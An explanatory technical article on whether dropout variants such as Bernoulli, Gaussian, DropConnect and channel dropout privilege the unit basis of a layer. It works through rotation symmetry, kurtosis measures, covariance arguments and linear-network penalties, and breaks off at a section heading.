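# Which basis each kind of dropout privileges: Bernoulli dropout, Gaussian dropout, DropConnect and channel dropout

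## Dropout noise and what it means for a network's axes to be special

Dropout is a family of methods for training neural networks that disturb the network with random noise at every training step. In the best-known form, each of the network's internal values is randomly either kept or set to zero. Srivastava, Hinton and colleagues (2014), in *Dropout*, describe it as a remedy for overfitting, in which a large network fits accidents of its training data that do not recur in new data. Other versions randomly zero individual weights or whole feature maps, or multiply by Gaussian random numbers instead of zeros and ones.

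Srivastava and colleagues argued that without dropout, units come to correct one another's mistakes, and that dropout prevents this because no unit is reliably present, so each has to be useful by itself. If they are right, single units are a good place to look for what a network has learned. Otherwise, the learned quantities may be spread across many units, in which case inspecting units one by one will mostly reveal mixtures.

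Their evidence was a pair of autoencoders (networks that learn to reproduce their input), each with 256 hidden units, trained on images of handwritten digits. The two reconstructed new images about equally well. Without dropout, individual units did not seem to detect anything meaningful. With half the units dropped at each step, they seemed to detect edges, strokes and spots. The comparison is suggestive, but it was made by eye, and both networks passed their hidden units through a function that itself singles out individual units. Isolating the noise's effect takes a little linear algebra.

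### Rotating a layer

The smallest piece of a network in which this question arises has two weight matrices. The first, $W$, turns an input $x$ into a list of $n$ numbers, $h = Wx$, and the second, $U$, turns that list into an output, $y = Uh$. The list $h$ is the layer's activation vector, and each of its coordinates is a unit, or neuron. This vector lies in an $n$-dimensional space with one axis per unit. A feature is a property of the input that the layer represents as a direction in this space. The more strongly the property is present, the further $h$ extends in that direction.

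A rotation is an orthogonal change of basis: a matrix $Q$ with $Q^\top Q = I$, which keeps all lengths and angles. (Mirror images count as rotations here.) Replace $W$ by $QW$ and $U$ by $UQ^\top$. The output becomes

$$UQ^\top Q W x = UWx,$$

which is what it was before, for every input. But the activation vector is now $Qh$, and the units hold different things. Suppose unit 1 alone responded to dogs. After a rotation of 45 degrees in the plane of units 1 and 2, both respond to dogs, each at about 0.71 of the old strength, and the network still computes the same function. So the discovery that unit 1 is a dog detector would have been an accident of the coordinates. The axes carry no meaning.

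Any invertible matrix cancels in the same way as a rotation if the next weights are multiplied by its inverse, as *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) points out for word embeddings. Rotations deserve separate treatment because, unlike changes that stretch the space, they also preserve the distribution of noise that is equally strong in all directions and the total squared size of the weights, which many training procedures penalize.

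Most layers do not have this freedom, because they apply a function to each unit separately. The most common is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. For example, ReLU turns $h = (1, -1)$ into $(1, 0)$. Rotating $h$ by 45 degrees first gives $(\sqrt2, 0)$, which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives $(1, -1)$. The result is different, so adjusting the next layer by $Q^\top$ cannot cancel the rotation.

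*On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (Godfrey, Brown and colleagues, 2022) identifies, for each such function, the invertible matrices $A$ for which applying $A$ before the function has the same effect as applying some invertible matrix $B$ after it. With no function, every invertible matrix qualifies. With ReLU, only permutations combined with positive rescalings qualify, and with the logistic function, only permutations do. Permutations reorder the units and rescalings change their scale, but neither mixes them.

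They also tested this on a small image classifier by transforming the values entering a ReLU layer, freezing the network up to that point and retraining the rest for 50 epochs. A random rotation lowered accuracy significantly more than a random permutation with rescaling did.

This is why a layer without a unit-by-unit function is the clean place to test dropout. In a ReLU layer the axes are special before anyone adds noise, and if features turn out to lie along them, ReLU may be the whole explanation. In a purely linear layer, two training runs that differ only in their noise can show what the noise does. A convenient example is what Elhage, Hume and colleagues call the ReLU-output model, a small autoencoder that squeezes its input through a narrower hidden layer $h = Wx$ and reconstructs it as

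$$x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top W x + b).$$

The ReLU acts only on the output. Replacing $W$ with $QW$, where $Q$ is orthogonal, leaves $W^\top W$ unchanged, so when there is no noise, rotating the hidden layer doesn't change the output.

### Privileged is weaker than aligned

A privileged basis is a set of axes that the architecture or the training treats differently from rotated axes. We can test for one by rotating a network's starting weights by $Q$, as above, and then training it. No basis is privileged if, for every $Q$, the result has the same distribution over the randomness in training as the rotated version of what training would have produced without the rotation. ReLU privileges a basis through the architecture. Dropout, if it privileges a basis, does so through the training, and the finished network need not contain any trace of the cause, since the noise is normally off once training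 ends.

Axis alignment is a stronger property than having a privileged basis. It means that the learned features lie along the privileged axes, with roughly one feature per unit. A privileged basis makes it worth asking whether features align this way, but it "doesn't guarantee" that they do, as Elhage and colleagues note.

The axes can be privileged while features lie off them for at least two reasons. First, the layer may have too few units. Suppose a layer of two units stores five features, each in its own direction. The axes offer only four directions (two units, each positive or negative), so at least one feature has to lie off them, however sharply training distinguishes the axes. Storing more features than there are units, in directions that are not all orthogonal, is called superposition. Second, the special treatment of the axes may itself push features off them. Noise that removes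 single units could favor spreading a feature over many units, so that losing any one has little effect. Dropout would then privilege the axes and produce the opposite of alignment, which the definition allows.

A layer can have polysemantic units, which respond to several unrelated features, without being in superposition. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that a rotation can make units polysemantic while the feature directions stay perfectly orthogonal. They therefore define superposition by the feature directions, not by the units.

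There is evidence that learned activations tend to align with the directions an activation function privileges. *The Spotlight Resonance Method* (2025) used activation functions whose privileged directions can be rotated or changed in number. The learned activations aligned with those directions and not with the standard axes as such. A follow-up, *Emergence of Quantised Representations Isolated to Anisotropic Functions* (2025), describes this result as a tendency, which seems the right strength for the claim. Whether dropout noise has a similar tendency is a separate question, and the answer may well depend on the kind of noise.

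### The noise schemes

Here $\tilde h$ is the noisy activation vector, $q$ is the keep probability (the chance that a value survives) and $p = 1 - q$ is the drop rate. Other authors also use $p$ for the drop rate, but Srivastava and colleagues use it for the keep probability.

**Unit dropout** multiplies each unit by its own coin flip and divides the survivors by $q$:

$$\tilde h_i = \frac{m_i}{q}\, h_i, \qquad m_i \sim \text{Bernoulli}(q).$$

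The main version in Srivastava and colleagues' paper leaves the retained units unscaled during training and multiplies the weights by $q$ afterwards. This is equivalent to dividing by $q$ during training, once the learning rate and starting weights are adjusted to match. Dividing by $q$ gives the multiplier $m_i/q$ a mean of 1 and a variance of $s = p/q$, which is the noise strength. It is 1 when half the units are dropped and 0.25 when a fifth are.

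**Multiplicative Gaussian noise**, or Gaussian dropout, comes from the same paper and replaces the coin flip with a bell curve:

$$\tilde h_i = (1 + \sqrt{s}\,\varepsilon_i)\, h_i, \qquad \varepsilon_i \sim N(0, 1).$$

With $s = p/q$, the multiplier has the same mean and variance as in unit dropout, so the two schemes differ only in the shape of the distribution. They performed similarly in practice. On handwritten digits, the error was 1.08% with unit dropout and 0.95% with Gaussian noise, and on the small color photographs of CIFAR-10 it was 12.6% and 12.5%. The random numbers $\varepsilon_i$ have no preferred direction, but the noise they produce depends on the network's axes because each one multiplies a particular unit. A unit at zero receives no noise, and a large one receives a lot.

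**DropConnect** masks weights instead of units:

$$\tilde h = \frac{1}{q}\,(M \odot W)\,x, \qquad M_{ij} \sim \text{Bernoulli}(q),$$

where $\odot$ multiplies two matrices entry by entry. Wan, Zeiler and colleagues (2013), in *Regularization of Neural Networks using DropConnect*, introduced it as a generalization of dropout, without the factor $1/q$ and with a fresh mask for every training example. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 units, unit dropout on the output flips a thousand coins and DropConnect flips a million.

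**Channel dropout**, also called spatial dropout, belongs to convolutional networks, the standard design for images, where a layer's output is a stack of feature maps. Each map, or channel, records the response of one learned filter at every position in the image. All positions in a map share one coin flip:

$$\tilde h_{c,u} = \frac{m_c}{q}\, h_{c,u}, \qquad m_c \sim \text{Bernoulli}(q),$$

with $c$ the channel and $u$ the position. Tompson, Goroshin and colleagues (2014), in *Efficient Object Localization Using Convolutional Networks*, devised it while training networks to locate human joints in photographs. Ordinary dropout had slowed their training without preventing overfitting, and they blamed the strong correlation between neighboring positions: when one value drops out, the one next to it carries nearly the same information.

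**Isotropic noise** is the control case. It has the same distribution in every direction, and the simplest example is Gaussian noise added with equal variance on all axes:

$$\tilde h = h + \sigma\varepsilon, \qquad \varepsilon \sim N(0, I).$$

Rotating $\varepsilon$ gives a vector with the same distribution, so this noise singles out no axes. Adding noise to a network's values is older than dropout. Srivastava and colleagues cite the denoising autoencoders of 2008, which learn to restore corrupted inputs. The variance $\sigma^2$ cannot be compared directly with $s$, because added noise does not grow with the activation. A network can make the added noise negligible by enlarging $W$ and shrinking $U$, unless something else in the training keeps the weights small.

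### Measuring alignment

Suppose someone hands over a trained network and asks whether its features favor the axes. Usually nobody knows what the features are, so a measurement that needs only the activations is valuable. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, proposed kurtosis, a measure of how heavy a distribution's tails are. Treat the $n$ coordinates of one activation vector as $n$ samples, with mean $\bar h$, and compute

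$$\kappa(h) = \frac{\frac{1}{n}\sum_i (h_i - \bar h)^4}{\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_i (h_i - \bar h)^2\right)^2},$$

then average over many inputs.

If the features point in random directions, the kurtosis should be about 3. A random direction is usually generated by drawing every coordinate from the same Gaussian and rescaling the vector to length one. Each feature therefore adds a nearly Gaussian number to each coordinate, and the sum is also nearly Gaussian, with a kurtosis near 3. At the other extreme, a vector with one active unit out of 512 has a kurtosis of about 510. Small layers need a correction because the expected kurtosis for $n$ Gaussian coordinates is $3(n-1)/(n+1)$. This is 2.99 for 512 units but only 2 for five, so the correction matters for toy models.

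In a wide layer, an average kurtosis well above 3 is strong evidence of a privileged basis, because a randomly chosen orientation would almost never produce it. However, it does not identify the cause. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah found high values in a transformer whose architecture gave little reason to expect them, and tentatively attributed them to the optimizer.

A kurtosis of 3 is much weaker evidence that a basis is not privileged. They note that the features themselves might have Gaussian values, in which case even a perfectly aligned layer, with exactly one feature per unit, would have a kurtosis of 3. Non-Gaussian features can also produce this value. If every unit is either off or on at one fixed value, the kurtosis is 3 when about 21% of units are on and 1 when half are. The measure works best when features are sparse, meaning that few are active at once. Kurtosis also depends only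 on how activations are distributed relative to the axes, so it can be 3 for a basis that training treats specially if no features align with that basis.

The other tool is to repeat the measurement on a randomly rotated copy of the activations, $Qh$, using the same inputs and a random rotation $Q$. The copy contains the same information, and the next layer could use it equally well with $UQ^\top$ in place of $U$, so any difference in the score is due to the axes. For kurtosis, the copy checks that the score returns to about 3, and it provides a baseline for measures that have no theoretical value to compare against.

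In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) used such a copy to test whether single units are more interpretable than random mixtures of units, which earlier work had denied. They counted the distinct visual concepts, from a large collection of labeled images, that matched at least one of the 256 units in the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an image classifier. A random rotation lowered the count by 80%, and partial rotations lowered it by less.

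That network used ReLU, so the result doesn't show what made the axes special. Godfrey and colleagues repeated the test on a ResNet-50, a later image classifier, and on two comparable networks with no activation function at the point of measurement. In the ordinary ResNet-50, the count of concept-matching units fell with rotation as before. It stayed level in the ResNet-50 without the ReLU and rose in the third network, which they don't explain. Both altered networks had far fewer of these units in any basis, so the count had less room to fall. Still, a layer with no privileged basis should give a level count. If the count began to fall with rotation once training added dropout to such a layer, the noise would be the most likely cause.

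## Which rotations survive noise applied to activations

For noise applied to activations, a short calculation shows which axes the noise singles out, before anyone trains a network. Write $N(h)$ for the noisy version of an activation vector $h$. A rotation $Q$ survives the noise if

$$Q\,N(h)\ \text{ has the same distribution as }\ N(Qh)\quad\text{for every } h.$$

The left side applies the noise and then the rotation, and the right side reverses the order. If the order makes no difference, the noise acts the same way on the rotated layer as on the original. If every rotation survives, the noise has no preferred axes. Bird (2026), in *Isotropic Activation Functions Enable Deindividuated Neurons and Adaptive Topologies*, calls this kind of relation a probabilistic symmetry. Bird mentions using it for random starting weights, but it fits noise equally well.

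Passing this test has a consequence for training. Take the linear layer $y = UWx$ again. With noise, its output is $U N(Wx)$. Replace $W$ by $QW$ and $U$ by $UQ^\top$, and the output becomes $UQ^\top N(QWx)$. If $Q$ survives, this has the same distribution as

$$UQ^\top Q\,N(Wx) = U N(Wx).$$

So the loss, averaged over the noise, is the same at both sets of weights, and its gradient at the rotated weights is the original gradient rotated by $Q$. If two runs of gradient descent on this averaged loss start with weights that differ by the rotation $Q$, their weights still differ by $Q$ after every step. The trained layer is therefore as likely to end up in any given orientation as in that orientation rotated by $Q$, provided the starting distribution favors no orientation, as with independent Gaussian weights of equal variance.

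*Noise misleads rotation invariant algorithms on sparse targets* (2024) gives the corresponding argument for the inputs of a network. If the first layer is fully connected and starts from Gaussian weights, rotating all the inputs doesn't change the predictions that gradient descent produces, because the first-layer weights rotate with them. If each first-layer weight is instead a product of two trainable numbers, the network can still compute the same functions, but its training depends on the input axes. Dropout could similarly make a hidden layer's training depend on that layer's axes.

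Failing the test is less conclusive than passing it, because the noise can act differently on two orientations without that difference affecting the loss.

### Independent masks leave only signed permutations

Unit dropout and multiplicative Gaussian noise both give unit $i$ noise with mean zero and variance $s h_i^2$. The masks on different units are independent, so in both cases the covariance matrix of the noise is

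$$C(h) = s\,\mathrm{diag}(h_1^2, \dots, h_n^2).$$

If $Q$ survives, the covariances on the two sides of the test must agree, so $Q\,C(h)\,Q^\top = C(Qh)$ for every $h$. Testing the axis vectors is enough. Let $h$ be 1 in place $k$ and 0 elsewhere, so that $Qh$ is the $k$-th column of $Q$, written $c$. The left side is then $s\,cc^\top$, whose entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is $s\,c_i c_j$. The right side is $s\,\mathrm{diag}(c_1^2,\dots,c_n^2)$, which is zero off the diagonal. Hence $c_i c_j = 0$ whenever $i \neq j$, so $c$ has only one nonzero entry, which must be $1$ or $-1$ because $Q$ preserves lengths. The columns of $Q$ are also perpendicular, so no two of them have their nonzero entry in the same row. $Q$ is therefore a signed permutation, which only reorders the units and flips some of their signs.

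All signed permutations survive. The masks have identical distributions, so it doesn't matter which unit gets which, and multiplying a unit by its mask commutes with flipping its sign. A layer of $n$ units has $2^n n!$ signed permutations. For two units there are eight, made up of four rotations by multiples of 90 degrees and four reflections. The number is finite for a layer of any size, so there is always some angle below which no rotation survives.

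The proof uses the variance and independence of the masks but not the shape of their distribution, so it also covers other mask distributions. In *Removing the Feature Correlation Effect of Multiplicative Noise*, Zhang, Zhang and Li (2018) treat Bernoulli, Gaussian and uniform masks as one family and found that the three gave similar performance. The covariance shows that they single out the same axes, which similar performance alone would not show.

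The same group of rotations also appears in networks without noise. *Architecture Induces Structural Invariant Manifolds of Neural Network Training Dynamics* (2025) shows that permutations and sign flips are symmetries of a network whose activation function is odd ($f(-z) = -f(z)$), as with tanh. So dropout in a linear layer preserves the same rotational symmetries as a unit-by-unit tanh, while a ReLU preserves only the permutations. Adding dropout to a ReLU or tanh layer therefore breaks no further symmetry, though it may change how strongly training favors the axes.

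The mask determines which axes dropout privileges. These axes coincide with the units only because the usual mask acts on the units. *Data Dropout in Arbitrary Basis for Deep Network Regularization* (Rahmani and Atia, 2017) defines dropout for any orthonormal basis, with ordinary dropout as a special case.

Dropout does not fix the sizes of the units. If $D$ is a diagonal matrix that multiplies each unit by its own nonzero number, then masking and rescaling commute:

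$$\frac{m_i}{q}\,(d_i h_i) = d_i\left(\frac{m_i}{q}\,h_i\right).$$

In the linear layer, replacing $W$ by $DW$ and $U$ by $UD^{-1}$, with $D$ diagonal and invertible, gives the same noisy output for every mask. The argument about columns also works for any invertible matrix in place of $Q$, and shows that the only such matrices that commute with the mask are permutations combined with rescalings. Dropout therefore privileges certain directions without fixing the scale of activations along them.

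The freedom to rescale units affects kurtosis, which rises if one unit is a hundred times larger than the rest. Dropout alone doesn't discourage this, but a penalty on the size of the weights usually does. The ReLU-output model doesn't have this freedom, because it uses $W$ both to encode and to decode, and replacing $W$ by $DW$ changes $W^\top W$ unless every $d_i$ is $1$ or $-1$.

### The same vector in two orientations

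If dropout drops each of two units independently with probability $1/2$, then $s = 1$. For $h = (1, 1)$, the noisy vector is $(0,0)$, $(2,0)$, $(0,2)$ or $(2,2)$, each with probability $1/4$. The noise has covariance $\mathrm{diag}(1,1)$, so its variance is the same in every direction.

Rotating $h$ by 45 degrees gives $(1.414, 0)$. Dropout then leaves the second unit at zero and sets the first to either $0$ or $2.828$, so the noisy vector always lies on the first axis and its covariance is $\mathrm{diag}(2, 0)$.

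The total variance is 2 in both cases because the variances $s h_i^2$ add up to $s\|h\|^2$, and a rotation keeps the length of $h$. The orientation changes the direction of the noise. When $h$ lies on an axis, all of the noise lies along $h$, so the feature gets stronger or weaker but there is no noise in the perpendicular direction. When $h$ lies halfway between the axes, half the variance lies along $h$ and half lies perpendicular to it, where the layer may be storing something else.

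More generally, the variance of the noise in the direction of a unit vector $u$ is $s\sum_i u_i^2 h_i^2$. If a feature is spread equally over $k$ units, the noise along the feature's direction has variance $s\|h\|^2/k$, and the remaining $s\|h\|^2(1 - 1/k)$ is orthogonal to it. Whether training favors spreading features or concentrating them depends on how the loss weighs errors along the feature against errors orthogonal to it.

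The example also shows why the test has to cover every $h$. The covariance at $(1,1)$ is round, so checking only that point could wrongly suggest that dropout has no preferred axes.

### Gaussian noise can have preferred axes

Gaussian dropout multiplies each unit by a random number, so its noise has the same covariance as that of any other independent mask of equal strength, including a Bernoulli mask. At $h = (1.414, 0)$, the noise is $(1.414\,\varepsilon_1, 0)$, which is Gaussian along the first axis and zero along the second. Gaussian dropout is often expected to disturb the rotation symmetry less than Bernoulli dropout because people associate Gaussian noise with having no preferred axes, but the covariance depends on the axes in both cases.

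Added isotropic Gaussian noise, by contrast, privileges no basis, because $Qh + \sigma Q\varepsilon$ has the same distribution as $Qh + \sigma\varepsilon$ for every rotation $Q$.

The Gaussian shape is necessary here, at least if the noise in different units is independent. By Maxwell's theorem, if a random vector in two or more dimensions has independent coordinates and no rotation changes its distribution, then the coordinates are Gaussian with mean zero and equal variance. John Herschel proved this in 1850, and James Clerk Maxwell arrived at it ten years later in work on the velocities of gas molecules.

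If the coordinates are independent and each has density $f$, the joint density of two of them is $f(x)f(y)$. Rotational symmetry means that this product depends only on $x^2 + y^2$. An exponential turns a sum of squares into a product in this way, so $f(x)$ must be proportional to $e^{-x^2/2\sigma^2}$.

Both conditions are needed. A vector drawn uniformly from the surface of a sphere has no preferred axes and is not Gaussian, but its coordinates are not independent, because a large value in one limits how large the others can be. Independent Gaussian noise has preferred axes if it is stronger on some units than on others.

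Now consider noise that adds $+\sigma$ or $-\sigma$ to each unit, according to independent fair coin flips. By Maxwell's theorem it cannot treat all directions alike. Yet its covariance is $\sigma^2 I$, exactly that of isotropic Gaussian noise, and its third moments are zero in every direction. The first moment that depends on direction is the fourth. Along a unit vector $u$ it equals

$$\sigma^4\Big(3 - 2\sum_i u_i^4\Big).$$

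This is $\sigma^4$ along an axis and $2\sigma^4$ halfway between two axes. For isotropic Gaussian noise it is $3\sigma^4$ everywhere.

So plus-or-minus noise breaks the symmetry, but how much that matters depends on the loss. If the output is linear in the noise and the loss is squared error, the averaged loss depends only on the noise's mean and covariance, so it is the same for plus-or-minus noise and Gaussian noise that share them. The ReLU-output model applies a ReLU after the noise, so higher moments can also affect its averaged loss. Their effect should be small for weak noise, since at $\sigma = 0.1$, $\sigma^2$ is 0.01 and $\sigma^4$ is 0.0001.

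Shalova, Schlichting and Peletier (2024), in *Singular-limit analysis of gradient descent with noise injection*, show how a difference in covariance can move the weights. They study gradient descent with very small steps and weak noise, in a network with enough weights to reach zero loss in many ways. Without noise, the weights stop when they reach the zero-loss set, but noise can keep them drifting along it in a direction that reduces half the sum of the loss's second derivatives with respect to the noise variables.

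The rotated copies of a linear layer all compute the same function, so if one has zero loss they all do, and this drift could rotate the layer from one copy to another. For added isotropic noise, the sum of second derivatives is the same for every copy, so it causes no rotation. Added plus-or-minus noise has the same covariance, so it causes no rotation at this order either. For dropout, the sum weights the second derivative in each unit by $h_i^2$, and in general this weighted sum depends on the layer's orientation.

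This does not automatically carry over to Bernoulli dropout at low drop rates, where the noise has a small variance because it rarely drops a unit, but removes the unit entirely when it does. Shalova and colleagues point out that the third and higher moments of such masks shrink only as fast as the variance, and they need a different formula for Bernoulli masks on weights than for Gaussian ones. So the two kinds of dropout leave the same rotations free and have the same average effect under squared error with a linear output, but they can affect a network differently when a ReLU follows the noise.

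Even where noise pushes features toward individual units, it may not give each feature its own unit. Lecomte et al. found in *What Causes Polysemanticity?* that neural noise is one of several things that can make features share a neuron even when there are plenty of neurons for all of them. The random initial weights happen to tie some neuron to two features, and training then strengthens the overlap.

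### A control with dropout's strength and no axes

If a dropout experiment uses training without noise as its control, any difference might come from noise in general rather than from the axes of dropout noise. Plain added noise has no axes, but a network can reduce its effect by enlarging $W$ and shrinking $U$. A tenfold change in each cuts the variance that the noise contributes to the output a hundredfold. The same change does not reduce the variance from dropout, so after a long run the experiment might in effect be comparing dropout with no noise.

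Something like this seems to happen in practice when training treats the noise as fixed. Zhang and colleagues split each noisy value into a signal part and a noise part and blocked the gradient through the noise part. They predicted from their analysis that the features would then grow until the noise was small by comparison. Training did not converge until they combined the method with batch normalization, which keeps the scale of the values steady. The ReLU-output model is less prone to this problem than most because enlarging a matrix that both encodes and decodes would spoil the reconstruction. Even there, added noise of fixed strength disturbs an empty hidden layer as much as a full one, whereas dropout leaves an empty layer unchanged.

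A better control ties the strength of the noise to the length of $h$:

$$\tilde h = h + \sqrt{\frac{s\,\|h\|^2}{n}}\;\varepsilon, \qquad \varepsilon \sim N(0, I).$$

This control is derived from the requirements and is not an established training method. Each of the $n$ units receives noise of variance $s\|h\|^2/n$, so the mean $h$ and the total variance $s\|h\|^2$ are the same as under dropout. Every rotation survives because rotating $h$ does not change its length and rotating $\varepsilon$ does not change its distribution. With $s = 1$, both $(1,1)$ and $(1.414, 0)$ receive noise with covariance $\mathrm{diag}(1,1)$, which matches dropout's covariance at the first vector but not at the second. Bird similarly rescales the whole vector by a function of its length to build activation functions without preferred axes.

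When using this control, the gradient has to pass through $\|h\|$ as well as through $h$. Otherwise training will treat the noise as fixed, and the problem Zhang and colleagues had may return. The control also changes more than the axes. Dropout commutes with rescaling any single unit, but the matched noise commutes only with rescaling the whole layer. A difference between the two runs could in principle come from the sizes of the units, so it is worth checking those before attributing the difference to the axes.

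The nearest published relative is RotationOut, which Hu and Póczos (2019), in *RotationOut as a Regularization Method for Neural Network*, proposed as a replacement for dropout. It pairs up the units at random and turns each pair by a random angle $\theta$, with a correction for length. If $u$ and $v$ are partners, they become

$$u' = u + v\tan\theta, \qquad v' = v - u\tan\theta.$$

The noise in each unit thus comes from its partner's activation and not from its own. Setting the average of $\tan^2\theta$ equal to $s$ matches the total variance to dropout's, and the covariance is

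$$\frac{s}{n-1}\left(\|h\|^2 I - hh^\top\right).$$

This matrix rotates along with $h$, so RotationOut has no preferred axes at the level of covariance. It still fails the full test in layers of more than two units, because it pairs particular units. For example, with four units and $h$ on the first axis, the noise always lies along one of the other three axes. If $h$ is rotated 45 degrees in the plane of the first two axes, the noise often lies halfway between the third and fourth axes.

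RotationOut also puts no noise along $h$, whereas the matched Gaussian control puts $1/n$ of its variance there. Dropout in a fresh random basis at every step, which passes the full test, would put $3/(n+2)$ there. In a layer of 512 units, all three shares are below 1%, so the choice between them hardly affects the covariance. In a layer of two units, they are 0, 1/2 and 3/4. An experiment on a very small model could therefore get different answers from different controls, even though none of them has preferred axes in its covariance.

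Hu and Póczos compared RotationOut with dropout on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, training each network five times. A ResNet110 averaged 71.93% accuracy with no noise, 73.33% with dropout at its best drop rate and 74.23% with RotationOut at its best strength. The wider WideResNet28-10 averaged 78.05%, 78.77% and 79.76%, in the same order. They did not measure whether features lined up with units. But if noise with a rotation-free covariance improves accuracy at least as much as dropout does, dropout's usefulness against overfitting probably doesn't depend on singling out the units.

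## What averaging over the noise predicts in linear networks

The covariance calculation shows that rotating a layer changes the dropout noise, but not which orientation training would favor. For a layer that feeds a linear readout under squared error, we can work that out exactly, at any noise strength, by averaging the loss over the noise.

Let $t$ be the target output, and write the noisy activation vector as $h + \delta$, where $\delta$ has mean zero. Then

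$$\mathbb{E}\,\|t - U(h+\delta)\|^2 = \|t - Uh\|^2 + \mathbb{E}\,\|U\delta\|^2,$$

because the cross term is linear in $\delta$ and averages to zero. Independent masks give unit $i$ noise of variance $s h_i^2$, and that noise reaches the output through the unit's outgoing weights $u_i$, the $i$-th column of $U$. Averaging over the data as well gives

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|t - U\tilde h\|^2 = \mathbb{E}\,\|t - Uh\|^2 + s\sum_i \|u_i\|^2\,\mathbb{E}[h_i^2].$$

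The last term is the dropout penalty. A unit adds a lot to it only if the unit is strongly active and its outgoing weights are large. *On the Implicit Bias of Dropout* (Mianjy, Arora and Vidal, 2018) derives the penalty for uncorrelated inputs of unit variance, where $\mathbb{E}[h_i^2]$ is the squared length of the unit's incoming weights. *On the Regularization Properties of Structured Dropout* (Pal, Lane and colleagues, 2019) states it for arbitrary training data and extends it, under some assumptions, to dropout on the last hidden layer of a deep nonlinear network.

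The penalty depends on the mask only through $s$, so Bernoulli and Gaussian noise of equal $s$ give exactly the same penalty. They also give the same average gradient, but their individual updates differ. Training draws one mask at a time, and the gradient is quadratic in the noise, so its variance depends on the mask's third and fourth moments. When half the units drop out, the multiplier's fourth central moment is 1 for Bernoulli noise and 3 for Gaussian noise of equal $s$.

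The isotropic controls also add penalties. Adding noise of variance $\sigma^2$ to every unit gives a penalty of $\sigma^2\|U\|_F^2$, where $\|U\|_F^2$ is the sum of the squared entries of $U$. The control matched to dropout's total variance gives a penalty of $\frac{s}{n}\|U\|_F^2\,\mathbb{E}\|h\|^2$. Rotating the layer changes neither $\|U\|_F$ nor $\|h\|$, so these penalties are the same in every orientation.

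### Two features in two units

A tied linear network uses the same matrix to encode and decode, so its output is $W^\top W x$. Suppose it has two units, its inputs are two uncorrelated features of unit variance, and its target is $(3x_1, x_2)$. To match the target without noise, $W$ must represent the features in perpendicular directions with squared strengths (squared column lengths) of 3 and 1, but the layer can have any orientation.

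If the features lie along the units, the first unit's incoming and outgoing weight vectors each have squared length 3, and the second unit's each have squared length 1. The penalty is $s(3\cdot 3 + 1\cdot 1) = 10s$. If the features are at 45 degrees to the units, all four squared lengths are 2, and the penalty is $s(2\cdot 2 + 2\cdot 2) = 8s$. At a general angle $\theta$, the penalty is $s(8 + 2\cos^2 2\theta)$.

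| Noise | Aligned | 22.5 degrees | 45 degrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit dropout or Gaussian dropout | $10s$ | $9s$ | $8s$ |
| Matched isotropic noise | $8s$ | $8s$ | $8s$ |
| Added isotropic noise | $4\sigma^2$ | $4\sigma^2$ | $4\sigma^2$ |

So dropout does privilege the axes here, and it favors mixing the features across them. Alignment is the worst orientation available.

This happens only if the features' strengths differ. If both squared strengths are 2, the penalty is $8s$ at every angle. The noise still acts along the units, but the averaged loss is the same for every orientation.

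Rewriting the penalty shows where the advantage of mixing comes from. The mean squared output, $\mathbb{E}\|Uh\|^2$, doesn't change when the layer rotates, and expanding it gives

$$s\sum_i \|u_i\|^2\,\mathbb{E}[h_i^2] = s\Big(\mathbb{E}\|Uh\|^2 - \sum_{i\neq j} (u_i\cdot u_j)\,\mathbb{E}[h_i h_j]\Big).$$

The subtracted sum is large when pairs of units carry the same signal and push the output in the same direction. Redundancy lowers the penalty because when one unit drops out, the other still delivers part of the signal. In the example, the aligned units do not overlap and the penalty is the full $10s$, while at 45 degrees the overlap reduces it by $2s$.

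The size of the effect depends on the task. An ordinary autoencoder must reproduce its inputs at their original size, so without noise all its feature directions have length one. A layer with as many units as features then has $u_i\cdot u_j = 0$ in every orientation, and the penalty is the same for all of them. Orientation matters only when the noise shrinks some features more than others. For input variances of 3 and 1 and $s = 1$, with the two feature directions kept perpendicular, the lowest averaged loss is 2 for an aligned layer and about 1.91 at 45 degrees. If all the features have the same variance, this small difference disappears.

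### Equal units, in many orientations

Mianjy and colleagues prove the general version for tied networks with uncorrelated, unit-variance inputs. The penalty is then $s\sum_i\|w_i\|^4$, where $w_i$ is the weight vector of unit $i$. For a fixed total squared weight, this is smallest when all the weight vectors have equal length. They call such a network equalized, and show that every weight matrix has a rotation that equalizes it.

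They also show that every local optimum is equalized at any drop rate above zero. If one unit's weight vector is longer than another's, a small rotation in the plane of those two units makes their lengths more equal. The rotation leaves the noiseless loss unchanged and lowers the penalty, so the network was not at a local optimum. For untied networks they prove this only for global optima, where the product of the incoming and outgoing weight lengths is the same for every unit.

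The smallest possible penalty, $\frac{s}{n}\|W\|_F^4$, equals the penalty that the matched isotropic control gives in every orientation. Dropout and the control therefore have the same best input-output functions in this setting, but dropout also restricts how a function can be divided among the units.

Dropout also shrinks the features. In the two-unit example, by the formula of Mianjy and colleagues, it lowers both squared strengths by $2s/(1+s)$ as long as $s$ is at most 1. Dropping a fifth of the units leaves squared strengths of 2.6 and 0.6, and dropping half leaves 2 and 0, so the weaker feature disappears and the stronger one lies halfway between the axes. Both units then respond only to the stronger feature, which someone inspecting them one at a time could easily mistake for alignment.

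The experiments agree with the theory. In linear networks with 80 inputs, 120 outputs and either 20 or 80 hidden units, the variance across hidden units of the product of weight lengths fell steadily toward zero during training, and it fell faster with stronger noise. The noise strengths were 0.1, 0.5 and 1, and the results are averages over 50 runs.

Equalization constrains orientation much less in a wide layer than in a layer of two units. Making $n$ lengths equal imposes $n-1$ conditions, while rotations have $n(n-1)/2$ degrees of freedom. With two units there is one of each, so the only solutions are 45 degrees and its mirror images. With 512 units there are 511 conditions and 130,816 degrees of freedom, so a large family of orientations is equally good.

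A random orientation is close to that family. On average, it removes all but a fraction $2/(n+2)$ of the gap between the aligned penalty and the equalized one. This fraction is one half for $n = 2$ units and about 0.4% for $n = 512$. Rotating a wide linear layer that starts from random weights would therefore lower the penalty very little, and the layer's kurtosis would probably stay near 3 with or without dropout.

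### Where Bernoulli and Gaussian noise part

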